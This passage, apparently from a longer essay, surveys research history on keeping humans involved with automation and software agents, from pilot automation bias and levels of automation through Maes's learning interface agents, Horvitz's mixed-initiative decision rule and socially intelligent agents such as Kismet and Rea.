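In the 1999 experiment, *L* was about 38 percentage points. If *g* were 2 points, the limit would be 2/40, or 5 percent. The limit would be lower still if the missed events were also the most dangerous ones, as they might be in an aircraft.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had already found both kinds of error among airline pilots in 1998, so the errors were not limited to students, who may be more trusting than professionals. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Some pilots remembered instrument readings that supported the computer's false warning, although no such readings had appeared.

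### Ways of keeping the supervisor involved

Bainbridge wanted to keep automation, but suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. If a failure needs a response within seconds, that response has to be automatic, and if engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. She also noted the irony that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

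Endsley and Kiris's results suggested choosing an intermediate level of automation, so that the person still takes part in each decision. This sacrifices some of the speed that automation was supposed to bring, and it can also add work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Arye Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's.

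Under adaptive automation, the level of automation changes with the circumstances. Bainbridge describes an early version from 1979, by Yee-Yeen Chu and William Rouse. The computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting if the operator was steering by hand, or three if an autopilot was steering. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues studied such changes for the US Navy in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave the monitoring task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and found that they caught more failures after the automation resumed.

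Ten minutes of practice is an easy remedy, but switching between monitoring and controlling causes its own problems. People need time to switch, even when they choose the moment. They also have to know which tasks the computer is doing, or each may leave a task to the other. And people may not want help when a designer expects them to. In a 1972 paper that Bainbridge quotes, H. W. Sinaiko reported that operators let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

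In 1991, Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA, described a simpler safeguard for aircraft called "management by consent", in which the automation may not act until the pilot agrees. Under "management by exception", the automation acts unless the pilot objects. These correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6. Requiring consent involves the pilot but does not ensure that they understand what they are approving. When Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested management by consent in a simulator, airline pilots often agreed to actions without noticing that these conflicted with what they wanted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, whose users face a stream of requests for approval.

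### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They ranked the systems by "degree of automation", which rises when automation reaches a later stage of the task or a higher level within a stage. Software that recommends a climb has a higher degree than software that only predicts a conflict.

As the degree of automation rose, performance in routine work improved and workload tended to fall. But people's situation awareness and their performance when the automation failed both got worse. These declines were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which supports the advice Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave in 2000. Wickens and others later named the pattern the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder.

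Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the pattern held outside the laboratory. They tested licensed nuclear power plant operators under different degrees of automation in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Professional operators have years of training and work in crews, so they may be able to keep track of a plant in ways that a lone volunteer with a new task cannot.

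Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen and to the way the pair had assessed situation awareness. The study had no measure of routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off, and may have been too small to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings gave the lumberjack effect some support.

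The reply makes the nuclear study a weak refutation, but it doesn't establish that results from simpler tasks carry over to a control room. Older work by Ephrath and Laurence Young, cited by Bainbridge, gives a reason for caution. People controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to attend to. Automation may give an overloaded operator more awareness, because it frees time to look around. The meta-analysis is good evidence of a risk, especially when software selects the action, but a designer can't determine the size of that risk from the degree of automation alone.

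### Objections to a single scale

Some of the difficulty is that Sheridan and Verplank's scale combines two separate questions. The first six levels differ mainly in who chooses an action and who can prevent it, while levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person is told about it. A system can change on one without changing on the other. A pilot is far better placed to step in if the autopilot constantly shows what it is about to do than if it has the same authority but is silent. The FAA standard treats information as a separate requirement, under which an automated system should keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output.

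The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman places automation and human control on two separate axes, rejecting the implication of a single scale that a machine can gain control only if a person loses it. For example, a digital camera can set its own focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment, so both automation and the photographer's control over the picture are high.

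Wilson and colleagues object that the levels usually describe only who goes first and who takes the initiative. They want designers to also consider factors such as how much the person's task overlaps with the machine's and whether the two use the same information. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient and one who has seen only the computer's diagnosis might both work at level 5, but only the first has independent evidence.

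In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that researchers consider giving up levels of automation. Endsley defended them that year as a key part of design. Her defense has merit, since someone has to decide how much the machine will do, and the boundary between levels 5 and 6 still determines what happens when the operator doesn't respond. The higher levels are a poorer guide because they combine what the machine may do with what the person is told.

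## The 1980s and 1990s: the dispute over handing work to software agents

Pilots and plant operators train before taking charge of a machine, but in the 1980s computers spread to people with little or no training, first in offices and then at home. Designers disagreed about how to help them. Some wanted software that people could easily operate by hand, while others wanted software that would work out what its users were trying to do and do part of it for them.

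### Suchman's photocopier

Xerox wanted one of its photocopiers to work out what its users were doing. According to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), the reasoning was that if users couldn't understand the machine, engineers could design it to understand them. The copier had an "expert help system", a program that displayed instructions one at a time. The instructions followed a plan, a fixed series of steps from a goal, such as two-sided copies, to the finished job.

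Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed first-time users of a copier. They worked in pairs, so they told each other what they thought was happening. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis that became a well-known book in 1987, compared what they said and did with what the machine could detect. The copier registered only actions such as pressing a button or closing a cover, and not what people said, looked at or expected.

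Suppose two people want five two-sided copies of an article in a bound journal. The copier's plan begins with one single-sided copy of each page, which the users then feed back into the machine. They expect five copies, so when only one comes out they think something has gone wrong. The copier has registered a successful step and displays the next instruction, to load the pages and press Start. The users think it is telling them to repeat the failed job. Anyone standing next to them would hear the misunderstanding and clear it up.

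People can also miss a real mistake. If they press Start at the right moment with the wrong page on the glass, the copier displays the next step, and they take this as confirmation that the last step went well. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes Suchman as saying that the system "had such a limited access to what people were actually doing" that it couldn't follow them.

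Suchman traced the trouble to the idea that a plan controls what a person does. She contrasted European navigators, who chart a course and try to stay on it, with navigators from Truk, in the Pacific, who set off towards an island and adjust to the wind, the waves and the stars. The Trukese navigator can point to the island at any moment but can't describe the course. Suchman argued that all action is like Trukese navigation, even when there is a plan. People make plans and consult them, but a plan is too vague to settle what to do when a photocopier produces only one copy.

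Her recordings are a detailed study of beginners using one copier, so they show how such misunderstandings arise but not how common they are. More sensors would have prevented some of the misunderstandings. But people can press the same button for many reasons, so a system that infers their goal from the button press will sometimes be wrong, and this copier had no way to account for such errors.

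### Agents that learn by watching

One way to avoid this problem is to have the software guess less. In 1982 Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which the user acts on visible objects and sees the effect immediately. Someone who drags a file into a folder has told the computer exactly what to do, and can undo this by dragging it out again.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Laboratory, thought direct manipulation would not be enough because users have to start every task and monitor every event themselves. In a 1994 article that Brandeis University's *Agents* summarises, she proposed software modelled on a personal assistant, and considered how such an agent could become competent and how its user could come to trust it. Maes wanted the agent to learn by watching its user. Having users write rules for it took effort and skill, while having engineers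 supply its knowledge took even more work, and that knowledge would not change with the user's habits.

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) explains how two such agents worked, one for e-mail and one for scheduling meetings. The method suits repetitive work that varies from person to person.

1. The agent stores each situation together with what the user did. For an e-mail, the situation includes the sender, the recipients and the words in the subject line.
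2. When something new arrives, the agent finds the most similar stored cases, usually about five. A feature counts for more if it has been a good guide to the user's actions in the past.
3. Each of these cases adds 1/*d* to the score of the action the user took then, where *d* is its distance from the new case. The agent predicts the action with the highest score.
4. The agent calculates its confidence in the prediction.

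The confidence formula is:

confidence = [1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) / (*d*₂/*n*₂)] × (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/*N*

Here *d*₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and *n*₁ is the number of close cases with that action. *d*₂ and *n*₂ are the same figures for other actions, and *N* is the number of cases the agent consults.

For example, a user receives an invitation to a Friday meeting. In the five nearest cases, the user accepted three invitations, at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and declined two, at 0.8 and 1.0. The score for accepting is 5 + 2.5 + 2 = 9.5, and the score for declining is 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, so the agent predicts that the user will accept. Its confidence is 1 − (0.2/3)/(0.8/2), or about 0.83.

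The agent then compares its confidence with two thresholds. It suggests the action if its confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, and carries it out without asking if its confidence is above the higher "do-it" threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it would suggest accepting the invitation. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that are hard to undo. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, compare some agents to a backseat driver, who makes suggestions at every turn, and others to a taxi driver. Maes's agents could act like either, depending on their confidence.

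Maes expected trust to grow slowly, as it does with a new human assistant. An agent with few examples to learn from would rarely reach the confidence level needed to act alone, so its user would have time to learn how it behaved. The agent could also explain a suggestion by pointing to similar cases in which the user had taken the suggested action.

The agent went straight from suggesting actions to taking them, without announcing an action in time for the user to stop it. It kept a record of what it had done and showed this when the user asked, which is level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A user who had set the "do-it" threshold too low might first learn that the agent had wrongly declined an invitation from the colleague who sent it.

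Maes and Kozierok tested seven meeting agents with simulated users on several months' worth of scheduling problems. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected agents to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent. The simulation also left out the possibility that a real user might stop reading an agent's reports after a month without mistakes.

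### Maes against Shneiderman

Maes and Shneiderman debated each other at two conferences in early 1997. Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, published excerpts.

Maes argued that computing had outgrown direct manipulation. Twenty years earlier, a professional had used one computer, and every file was where that person had put it. Now the screen showed the Web, which changed constantly and which nobody had organised. Typical users were consumers who couldn't program their video recorders, and they had more and more to keep track of. Maes argued that people with too much to do have to delegate, as professors delegate to students.

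One of Maes's examples was Kasbah, a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and wait until near the end of two months to lower the price. Her group had tested it with 200 people. Maes added that delegation would still be necessary with better interfaces, because she would not want to repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

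Shneiderman wanted users to understand what was on the screen, feel in control, predict what the system would do, and take responsibility for the result. He called responsibility the central issue. He demonstrated FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Moving a slider removed films that were too long, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. In a similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, his group noticed odd lines that they took for a bug but that turned out to be drug arrests made in one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to look for a pattern nobody expected.

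He also cited Sheridan's work on supervisory control. Operators tend to switch off an automatic system when they don't know what it will do in an emergency, even if it could have helped. He thought that calling software "intelligent" or "autonomous" encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that its programmers or operators had caused. He later spoke of "computers in the loop", with people at the centre.

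Maes and Shneiderman conceded a good deal to each other. Maes said that users do give up some control to an agent, that they still need a well-designed interface so that they can bypass it, and that the most successful agents were nearly invisible. She had chosen tasks in which mistakes did little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user. He accepted adaptation below the surface, as when a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture, provided the driver could still predict what the pedal would do. He also praised Firefly, a service from Maes's company that recommended music and films by comparing people's tastes, though he said he couldn't find any agents on its website.

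Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they were working on different problems. His users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers were untrained people on the Web. This explains much of the dispute about displays, but not the dispute about responsibility. Maes said people should take responsibility for their agents and that the issue was no different for other software. That is convincing for Kasbah, whose users set the price, limit and deadline and could reasonably answer for any sale within those terms. The argument is weaker for an agent that has inferred its rules from watching its user, who may not know what they are.

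A small example came from Shneiderman's camera, which a colleague of Maes's used to take pictures during one of the debates. Almost all were out of focus because the camera focused on a small area in the centre of the frame, and the colleague, who didn't know this, had pointed that area at the background. Shneiderman blamed the colleague, himself for not explaining, and perhaps the manufacturer. He urged researchers to settle such matters by studying real users doing real tasks, but neither he nor Maes presented an experiment comparing the two approaches on the same task.

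### Lanier's charge

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, thought the trouble with agents was their effect on users. In *Agents of Alienation* he called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He argued that people defer to a program because it is supposed to be smart, and begin to think of it as a person. They then start to see themselves as similar to the program, and limit what they do to what it can represent. In his view, the agent then predicts them well only because they have become simpler.

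His example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer. He said its owners contorted themselves to write notes it could process, and emphasised tasks that happened to fit its database. In *My Problem with Agents* he compared this with the way people already arranged their lives to look good to credit-rating databases, and asked what would happen if agents influenced their taste in books or their choice of surgeon in the same way. He also predicted that advertisers would learn how to attract agents, and that people who didn't know how would become invisible.

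Maes answered a version of this charge in the debate. She agreed that people who don't repair their cars won't learn about cars, but said this didn't matter as long as they could call a mechanic. Her answer deals with lost skill, which is a smaller worry than Lanier's. Unlike a mechanic, who doesn't change where the owner wants to drive, an agent that chooses someone's music may change what that person likes.

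Lanier relies on his own observations, and the effect he describes is hard to measure. If an agent's predictions improve over a year, either the agent has learned about the user or the user has become more predictable. Maes and Kozierok's test can't distinguish between these explanations because simulated users have no habits to change. An experimenter would need to compare people who have an agent with similar people who don't, and see whether the first group's choices become narrower.

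Lanier would accept one remedy, letting users see and edit the agent's profile of them, though he thought the program would then no longer be an agent. Maes herself recommended something similar, making the agent's model of the user available to the user, and Shneiderman praised this advice.

### A rule for acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, proposed combining agents with direct manipulation. In a mixed-initiative design, either the person or the software may take the next step. The paper lists twelve principles, including taking the user's attention into account, making the automation easy to start or stop, and doing less when uncertainty is greater. In lectures in 2026, Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still called the paper "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems."

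Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's e-mail and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar, and from the user's actions. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

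The best choice depends on the probability *p* that the user has the goal, and on how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose the values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are these:

| | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.3 | 1 |
| LookOut asks | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Doing nothing is worth 0.3 when the user wants an appointment, because the user can still make one by hand. Leaving out the option of asking for now, the expected value of acting is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or just *p*. The expected value of doing nothing is 0.3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.7*p*. The two are equal when 1.7*p* = 1, so LookOut should act only if *p* is above 0.59. In general, the threshold *p*\* is:

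*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

*C* is how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing, here 1 − 0. *B* is how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing, here 1 − 0.3.

Asking has an expected value of 0.85*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), or 0.7 + 0.15*p*. Asking is worth more than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.3/0.85, or about 0.35, and acting is worth more than asking when *p* is above 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 0.35, ask between 0.35 and 0.82, and act above 0.82. At *p* = 0.59, where acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.59, asking is worth 0.79.

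Asking the user isn't always worth the interruption. If asking were worth only 0.6 when the user wanted an appointment and 0.4 when the user didn't, it would not be the best choice at any probability. The thresholds also depend on circumstances such as screen size. On a larger screen, an unwanted calendar window covers less of the user's work. If that raised the value of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, the threshold for acting without asking would fall from 0.59 to 0.42.

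Users of Maes's agents set the thresholds directly, while Horvitz's rule derives them from costs and benefits. The rule also partly answers Suchman. LookOut still had limited information about its user, but it treated its guess about the user's goal as uncertain and was designed to reduce the harm from mistakes. If it couldn't identify a day, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. If the user didn't answer its question, the animated character it sometimes used made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It is harder for an agent to give up when a delay causes damage, a problem that researchers on adjustable autonomy took up after 2000.

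### What the rule needs to know

The rule works only if *p* is accurate and the values are the user's own. Suppose a software company assumes that unwanted help is nearly harmless and gives it a value of 0.8, but the user would give it 0. If the program can't ask the user first, the threshold for acting falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or 0.22, so the program acts when *p* is 0.3. By the user's own values, acting is worth 0.3 and doing nothing is worth 0.79, so the program makes the user worse off even though it follows the rule correctly.

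Repetition makes the harm of an unwanted question harder to estimate. The rule treats each message as a separate decision, but the tenth unwanted question of the morning may annoy someone far more than the first. Horvitz let LookOut's users change the values or set the thresholds themselves. LookOut also learned how long to wait before offering help, because people spent more time reading long messages before they were ready to schedule anything.

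Microsoft's Office Assistant is the best-known example of help that people didn't want. Introduced in Office 97, it was an animated character, usually a paperclip, that offered advice while people worked. In 2004 Marie Gustafsson, a student at Lund University, examined how politely it behaved in *Making Agents Less Annoying*. The Assistant came from Lumière, a research project by Horvitz and his colleagues that estimated the probability that a user needed help. Lumière had a "volume control" that let users change the threshold for offering help. Gustafsson found the Assistant's behavior ironic given its origin in that project. She wrote that people who say they don't need help don't expect the helper to turn a somersault for half a minute before leaving.

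By Horvitz's reasoning, the somersault made an unwanted offer worse, so the Assistant should have appeared only when its guess was more likely to be right. It's harder to say how much of the annoyance came from poor guesses and how much from the character itself, since Shneiderman and others objected even to helpful animated characters. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001.

Gustafsson tried letting an agent learn from people's responses how disruptive its advice was. Her agent suggested moves in the board game Othello and gave fewer suggestions if the player ignored them. The agent's size and position on the screen showed how much advice to expect. Players found it less distracting than an agent that gave advice on every turn, and noticed that it adapted to them. But an ignored suggestion is ambiguous, much like a button press on Suchman's copier. The player may not want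 advice, or may want it but disagree with that move.

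## 1997 to 2002: socially intelligent agents and the human as partner

Maes and Horvitz saw the user mainly as someone with tasks that the agent had to identify. In the late 1990s another group of researchers asked what it would take for an agent to get to know its user. Kerstin Dautenhahn, then at the University of Reading, organised much of this research and used the phrase "the human in the loop" in its titles.

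### Friends and ants

*Ants don't have Friends* (Dautenhahn, 1997) contrasts the anonymous society of ants, which cooperate without knowing each other as individuals, with the individualised societies of primates. Bees, similarly, don't look for a bee that has been taken out of the hive. Primates recognise each other, so they can form friendships and alliances and learn from particular companions.

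Many roboticists of the time were building groups of simple robots modeled on insect colonies. Dautenhahn accepted that this might be enough for robots that dealt only with other robots. But she argued that people would have to feel comfortable with an agent before they accepted it as a companion, and that for this it had to be "a bit 'like us'".

Dautenhahn (1998), in *The art of designing socially intelligent agents*, turned this into a definition, under which a socially intelligent agent not only looks social to an observer but can also recognise and identify other agents, and establish and maintain relationships with them. A museum robot that greets everyone with the same joke might seem friendly, but it would fail this test when it repeated the joke to a visitor who came back the next day. In *Modelling Socially Intelligent Agents*, Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University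 similarly argued that social intelligence is more than intelligence plus interaction, because agents have to be able to tell each other apart and form individual relationships.

Dautenhahn thought such an agent would need a history. She drew on Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's hypothesis that people remember things and understand each other chiefly through stories. For example, someone who hears that a friend has missed a flight makes sense of it by recalling their own trips that went wrong. She proposed an "autobiographic agent", which has a body and keeps reconstructing the story of its own life, including its encounters with others.

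She also thought that people understand each other partly through empathy, an immediate bodily response to another person, and partly by fitting that person's situation into a longer life story. She thought reasoning alone was not enough, and her evidence was Antonio Damasio's patients with brain damage, who still knew the rules of social life but could no longer make decisions that served them well. These cases are good evidence that people need more than rules, but weaker evidence that machines do, because a machine might reach sensible social decisions without a body or feelings.

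### Designer, user and participant

In 1998, Dautenhahn described the human in the loop as a "designer of, user of and participant in social interactions", and said the agent has to suit the way this person thinks. For example, a robot might remind an elderly man to take his pills. Its designer decides that it should politely wait until he has stopped talking. The man is a user when he relies on the reminder, and also a participant when he teases the robot about its nagging and it answers, because what he says changes what it does next.

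Only the participant has to respond from moment to moment. The designer's influence comes earlier, when somebody decides what counts as social behaviour, and Dautenhahn argued that this decision doesn't stay with the designer. Agents that behave socially can change what people think being social is, so agents and human social life "co-evolve". The process can be set out as a slow loop:

1. Designers build their own idea of social behaviour into an agent.
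2. People deal with the agent every day and adapt to it.
3. Their idea of social behaviour shifts, and new forms of it may appear.
4. Designers, who are among these people, build the next agent.

If household robots always answered politely, however rudely people addressed them, children might come to see rudeness as a normal way to give orders. Designers of later robots would then have to decide whether those robots should object to rudeness.

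Dautenhahn expected people and agents to adapt to each other, but not equally. People are so good at adapting that they had learned to program video recorders and type commands at a computer. She wanted agents to do most of the adapting, since otherwise people would have to act, and perhaps think, like artificial agents. Lanier had made much the same complaint about the Newton, but he concluded that designers should give up on agents, whereas Dautenhahn wanted them to make agents more natural to deal with. However, people might also defer more easily to a more natural agent, which could worsen the problem Lanier described.

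Examples of people adapting to machines are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that agents change how people treat each other. A researcher would have to follow communities with and without agents for years, while telephones, e-mail and other influences were also changing those communities.

### Two calls for papers

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on socially intelligent agents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in November 1997, with Dautenhahn as chair. The call for participation, which Aaron Sloman (1997) posted as *CFP "Socially Intelligent Agents" AAAI FSS97*, mostly discusses what an agent needs to have "social expertise". The organisers complained that researchers used the word "social" in a vague, everyday sense that gave no basis for evaluation. They asked how human an agent had to look, how much social behaviour could consist of quick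 reactions, and which relationships people value for their own sake.

They also planned a game for the second day. Each group of participants would receive a common goal and rules that fixed its style of interaction. Software agents could join in, each with its own social style. Afterwards the groups would consider whether they had reached the goal, how long it took, how aggressive the discussion had been, and whether the agents had helped or hindered them. Anyone whose agent couldn't play could show it in a "Zoo".

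By the symposium of November 2000, in North Falmouth, Massachusetts, the human had moved into the subtitle. The call that Bruce Edmonds (2000) circulated for *Socially Intelligent Agents* gives eight examples of roles, which humans and agents alike may take: designers, users, observers, assistants, collaborators, competitors, customers and friends. A person can therefore assist an agent, and an agent can be a customer, as Kasbah's buying agents already were. The organisers set four themes:

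- *Connecting* covered the interface, the agent's body, emotion, and how an agent might infer what a person intends.
- *Learning and playing* covered agents as teachers, guides and friends, including uses in schools and rehabilitation.
- *Living* covered agents that influence people's opinions and behaviour, along with control, delegation, responsibility, deception and manipulation.
- *Growing up and evolving* covered the effects on society and culture, and ethics.

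In 1997 the organisers asked mainly how to give an agent social abilities, while in 2000 they asked more about what happens between the agent and a person. This was a change of emphasis, since the 1997 game had already put people inside the group under study, and designers of agent architectures were still welcome in 2000. But unlike the roles in research on automation, the eight roles do not include an operator, supervisor or reviewer. They include an observer, but the term doesn't imply the power to intervene. Control and responsibility appear as topics for discussion, but are not assigned to any role.

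AAAI (2000) lists 35 papers from the symposium, including one on Electric Elves, a set of office agents that had to decide when to ask people. A year later, Dautenhahn used the symposium's subtitle for her editorial *Socially intelligent agents* (2001), which opened a special issue of *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man and Cybernetics*. In 2002, Dautenhahn, Bond and colleagues published *Socially Intelligent Agents*, a 32-chapter book of work that had grown out of the symposium, with a different subtitle, *Creating Relationships with Computers and Robots*.

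### A robot that gets people to move

Kismet was a robot head at MIT with movable eyes, eyebrows, ears, lips and neck. The cameras in its eyes picked up fine detail in a narrow area, and two more cameras between the eyes covered a wider area less sharply. With these cameras, Kismet couldn't make out a distant face, saw only part of a face that was very close, and lost track of anything that moved too fast. *That Certain Look*, a paper by Breazeal and Fitzpatrick from the 2000 symposium, describes how Kismet's expressions prompt people to solve these problems for it.

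| Problem | What Kismet does | What the person is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| The person is too far away | Calls, partly by wiggling its ears | Come closer |
| The person is too close | Draws back with a stern expression | Back away |
| A person or toy moves too fast | Looks irritated | Slow down |

Breazeal and Fitzpatrick use the term social amplification for the way a small movement by the robot Kismet prompts a larger one from a person. Suppose Kismet leans back 5 centimetres and the person responds by stepping back 50. Kismet's movement helps its cameras slightly, and the person's movement provides the rest of the distance they need. The two form a control loop in which Kismet measures the distance, compares it with a comfortable range and signals the error, and the person corrects it. The person is in the loop in almost the same sense as a wartime gunner, since the cycle fails if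 nobody responds. Unlike a gunner, the person needs no training, because most people step back when someone leans away from them.

People tend to glance aside as they start to speak and to make eye contact when they are ready for an answer. Kismet also used these cues to slow a conversation to a rate that suited its speech processing.

The design avoids part of the trouble that Suchman found with the photocopier. Her users couldn't tell what the copier had detected, but anyone could see where Kismet was looking. Breazeal and Fitzpatrick note that people could often see that its vision was failing and guess what would help. A visitor might back away in the mistaken belief that Kismet disliked being crowded, and this would still help the robot fit the whole face into the picture.

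Breazeal and Fitzpatrick's evidence comes from early observations of people who knew nothing about Kismet. They found the eyes its most compelling feature, and thought they had the robot's attention only when its eyes followed a toy smoothly, not when it merely turned towards the toy. They tended to back away when it withdrew, and said its raised eyebrows were an important cue that it was their turn to speak. Breazeal and Fitzpatrick don't say how many people took part, and they don't compare Kismet with an expressionless robot. The observations suggest that the loop works, but it isn't clear how reliably, or how much of the effect depends on the face.

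### An estate agent that makes small talk

Researchers had some reason to expect people to respond to machines in this way. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's 1996 book, *The Media Equation*, collected their experiments showing that people react to computers much as they do to other people. *How about this weather?* (Bickmore and Cassell, 2000) cites Reeves and Nass's results on politeness, flattery, personality and favouritism towards one's own group. People liked a computer more when it flattered them, and they preferred one whose personality resembled their own, whether it expressed that personality in text or speech.

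In a related experiment from 1998, Youngme Moon had a computer tell people things about "itself" that gradually became more personal. People then found the computer more attractive, revealed more intimate information and were more likely to buy a product from it. These experiments strongly support the idea that people respond socially even to a simple machine. They do not establish that people believe the machine has a personality. Nor do they establish that the machine is socially intelligent in Dautenhahn's sense, since a computer can flatter someone without recognising them.

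Bickmore and Cassell tried to use such effects in Rea, a life-sized animated estate agent on a projection screen at the MIT Media Laboratory. Rea interviewed people about the home they wanted. Some of its questions were delicate, especially those about money, so Rea scored its "solidarity" with the user, and each topic required a minimum score. If the score was 4 and money required 5, Rea made small talk until it reached 5. In choosing what to say, Rea also considered whether a remark fitted the current topic, whether the user was likely to know about the subject, and whether it advanced the interview. In one example, Rea says that Boston has become more expensive and then asks what the user can afford.

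Changing the weights changed how Rea talked. A normal interview took 13 remarks. With less weight on solidarity, the interview took 7, and Rea asked about money in the second. With less weight on the task, it took 25, and Rea rambled about the weather, the laboratory and its own life.

The number rose because Rea had made small talk, regardless of how the user felt. The program ignored the content of many of the user's replies and needed only some reply to continue. A user who said "I'd rather not chat" could therefore have brought Rea closer to asking about their savings. By Dautenhahn's definition, Rea had little social intelligence because it did not recognise people or build relationships with individuals.

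It might still have earned their trust. Bickmore and Cassell, in *Relational Agents*, tested this with 18 people, most of them students. Half the design was a deception, because a person behind the screen controlled Rea, following scripts like those the program produced. One version of Rea stuck to business and the other also made small talk. Rea first showed an apartment that was twice as large as the person had asked for and cost twice what they could afford. It then showed one of the right size at 1.5 times what they could afford, and said that the price was negotiable. Bickmore and Cassell measured how far people moved towards the asking price:

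(*Z* − *X*) / (*Y* − *X*)

*X* is the rent the person said they could afford, *Y* is the asking price and *Z* is the rent they were finally willing to pay. Someone who could afford $1,000, saw an apartment at $1,500 and would pay $1,200 had moved 40 percent of the way (200/500) to the asking price.

Small talk made no significant difference to this figure. It also had essentially no effect on introverts' trust in Rea. Extroverts trusted Rea more when it made small talk, and seemed to need the small talk to reach the level of trust that introverts had without it. People who often took the initiative in the conversation felt more engaged when Rea made small talk, while passive people felt more engaged when it didn't.

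The differences between types of people are plausible, but there is very little evidence for them. Dividing 18 people by script and personality leaves four or five in each group, so a couple of unusual participants could create or hide an effect. The study also measured trust with a questionnaire, and the one measure that involved money showed no effect. Bickmore and Cassell then investigated whether small talk still builds trust when the agent has no visible body.

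Doris Dehn and Susanne van Mulken reviewed evaluations of animated agents in 1999 and found it doubtful that the agents improved people's performance, their engagement or even their impression of the agent's intelligence. They also pointed out that almost none of these agents had made use of their humanlike bodies. This point favours Kismet, whose movements served a purpose, but it leaves open whether Rea's body helped.

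### Growing up among people

At the 2000 symposium, Edmonds argued that people should be involved in an agent's development as more than its designers. In a review of the 2001 special issue of *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man and Cybernetics, Part A*, he complained that AI researchers usually develop agents in isolation and only later have them interact.

Edmonds proposed that an agent should build its self as people do, from those around it. A child learns who it is partly by taking others as a model for itself, and it understands others by taking itself as a model for them. Instead of following a designer's rule to apologise after a mistake, such an agent would see people apologise, try it, and learn from their reactions when an apology is welcome.

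He offered only the beginnings of an architecture for this, so the idea remained a proposal. Each agent would need a lot of time with people before it became useful, and nobody could predict exactly what it would learn. But the idea does address a weakness in Rea, whose designers decided beforehand what small talk was and how much of it was needed before Rea could ask about money. A quarter of a century later, *Humans Coexist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents* (2025) made a similar complaint, arguing that the usual practice of optimising agents and then deploying them makes them unsuitable for meaningful long-term interaction with people.

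### Shallowness, attachment and persuasion

Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues describe anthropomorphism in *Anthropomorphism* (2015) as the human tendency to see human-like shapes in the environment. It also gives designers an easy way to make an agent seem social. They can add a face and a few friendly phrases, and people will imagine the rest. Dautenhahn wrote in 1998 that she hoped to avoid this "shallowness" by basing agents on storytelling, empathy, a body and a history. The organisers of the 1997 symposium also raised the practical objection that people's reactions vary too much for a designer to plan a suitable response to each. A shallow agent could therefore succeed only in settings where little can happen, as in some kinds of entertainment.

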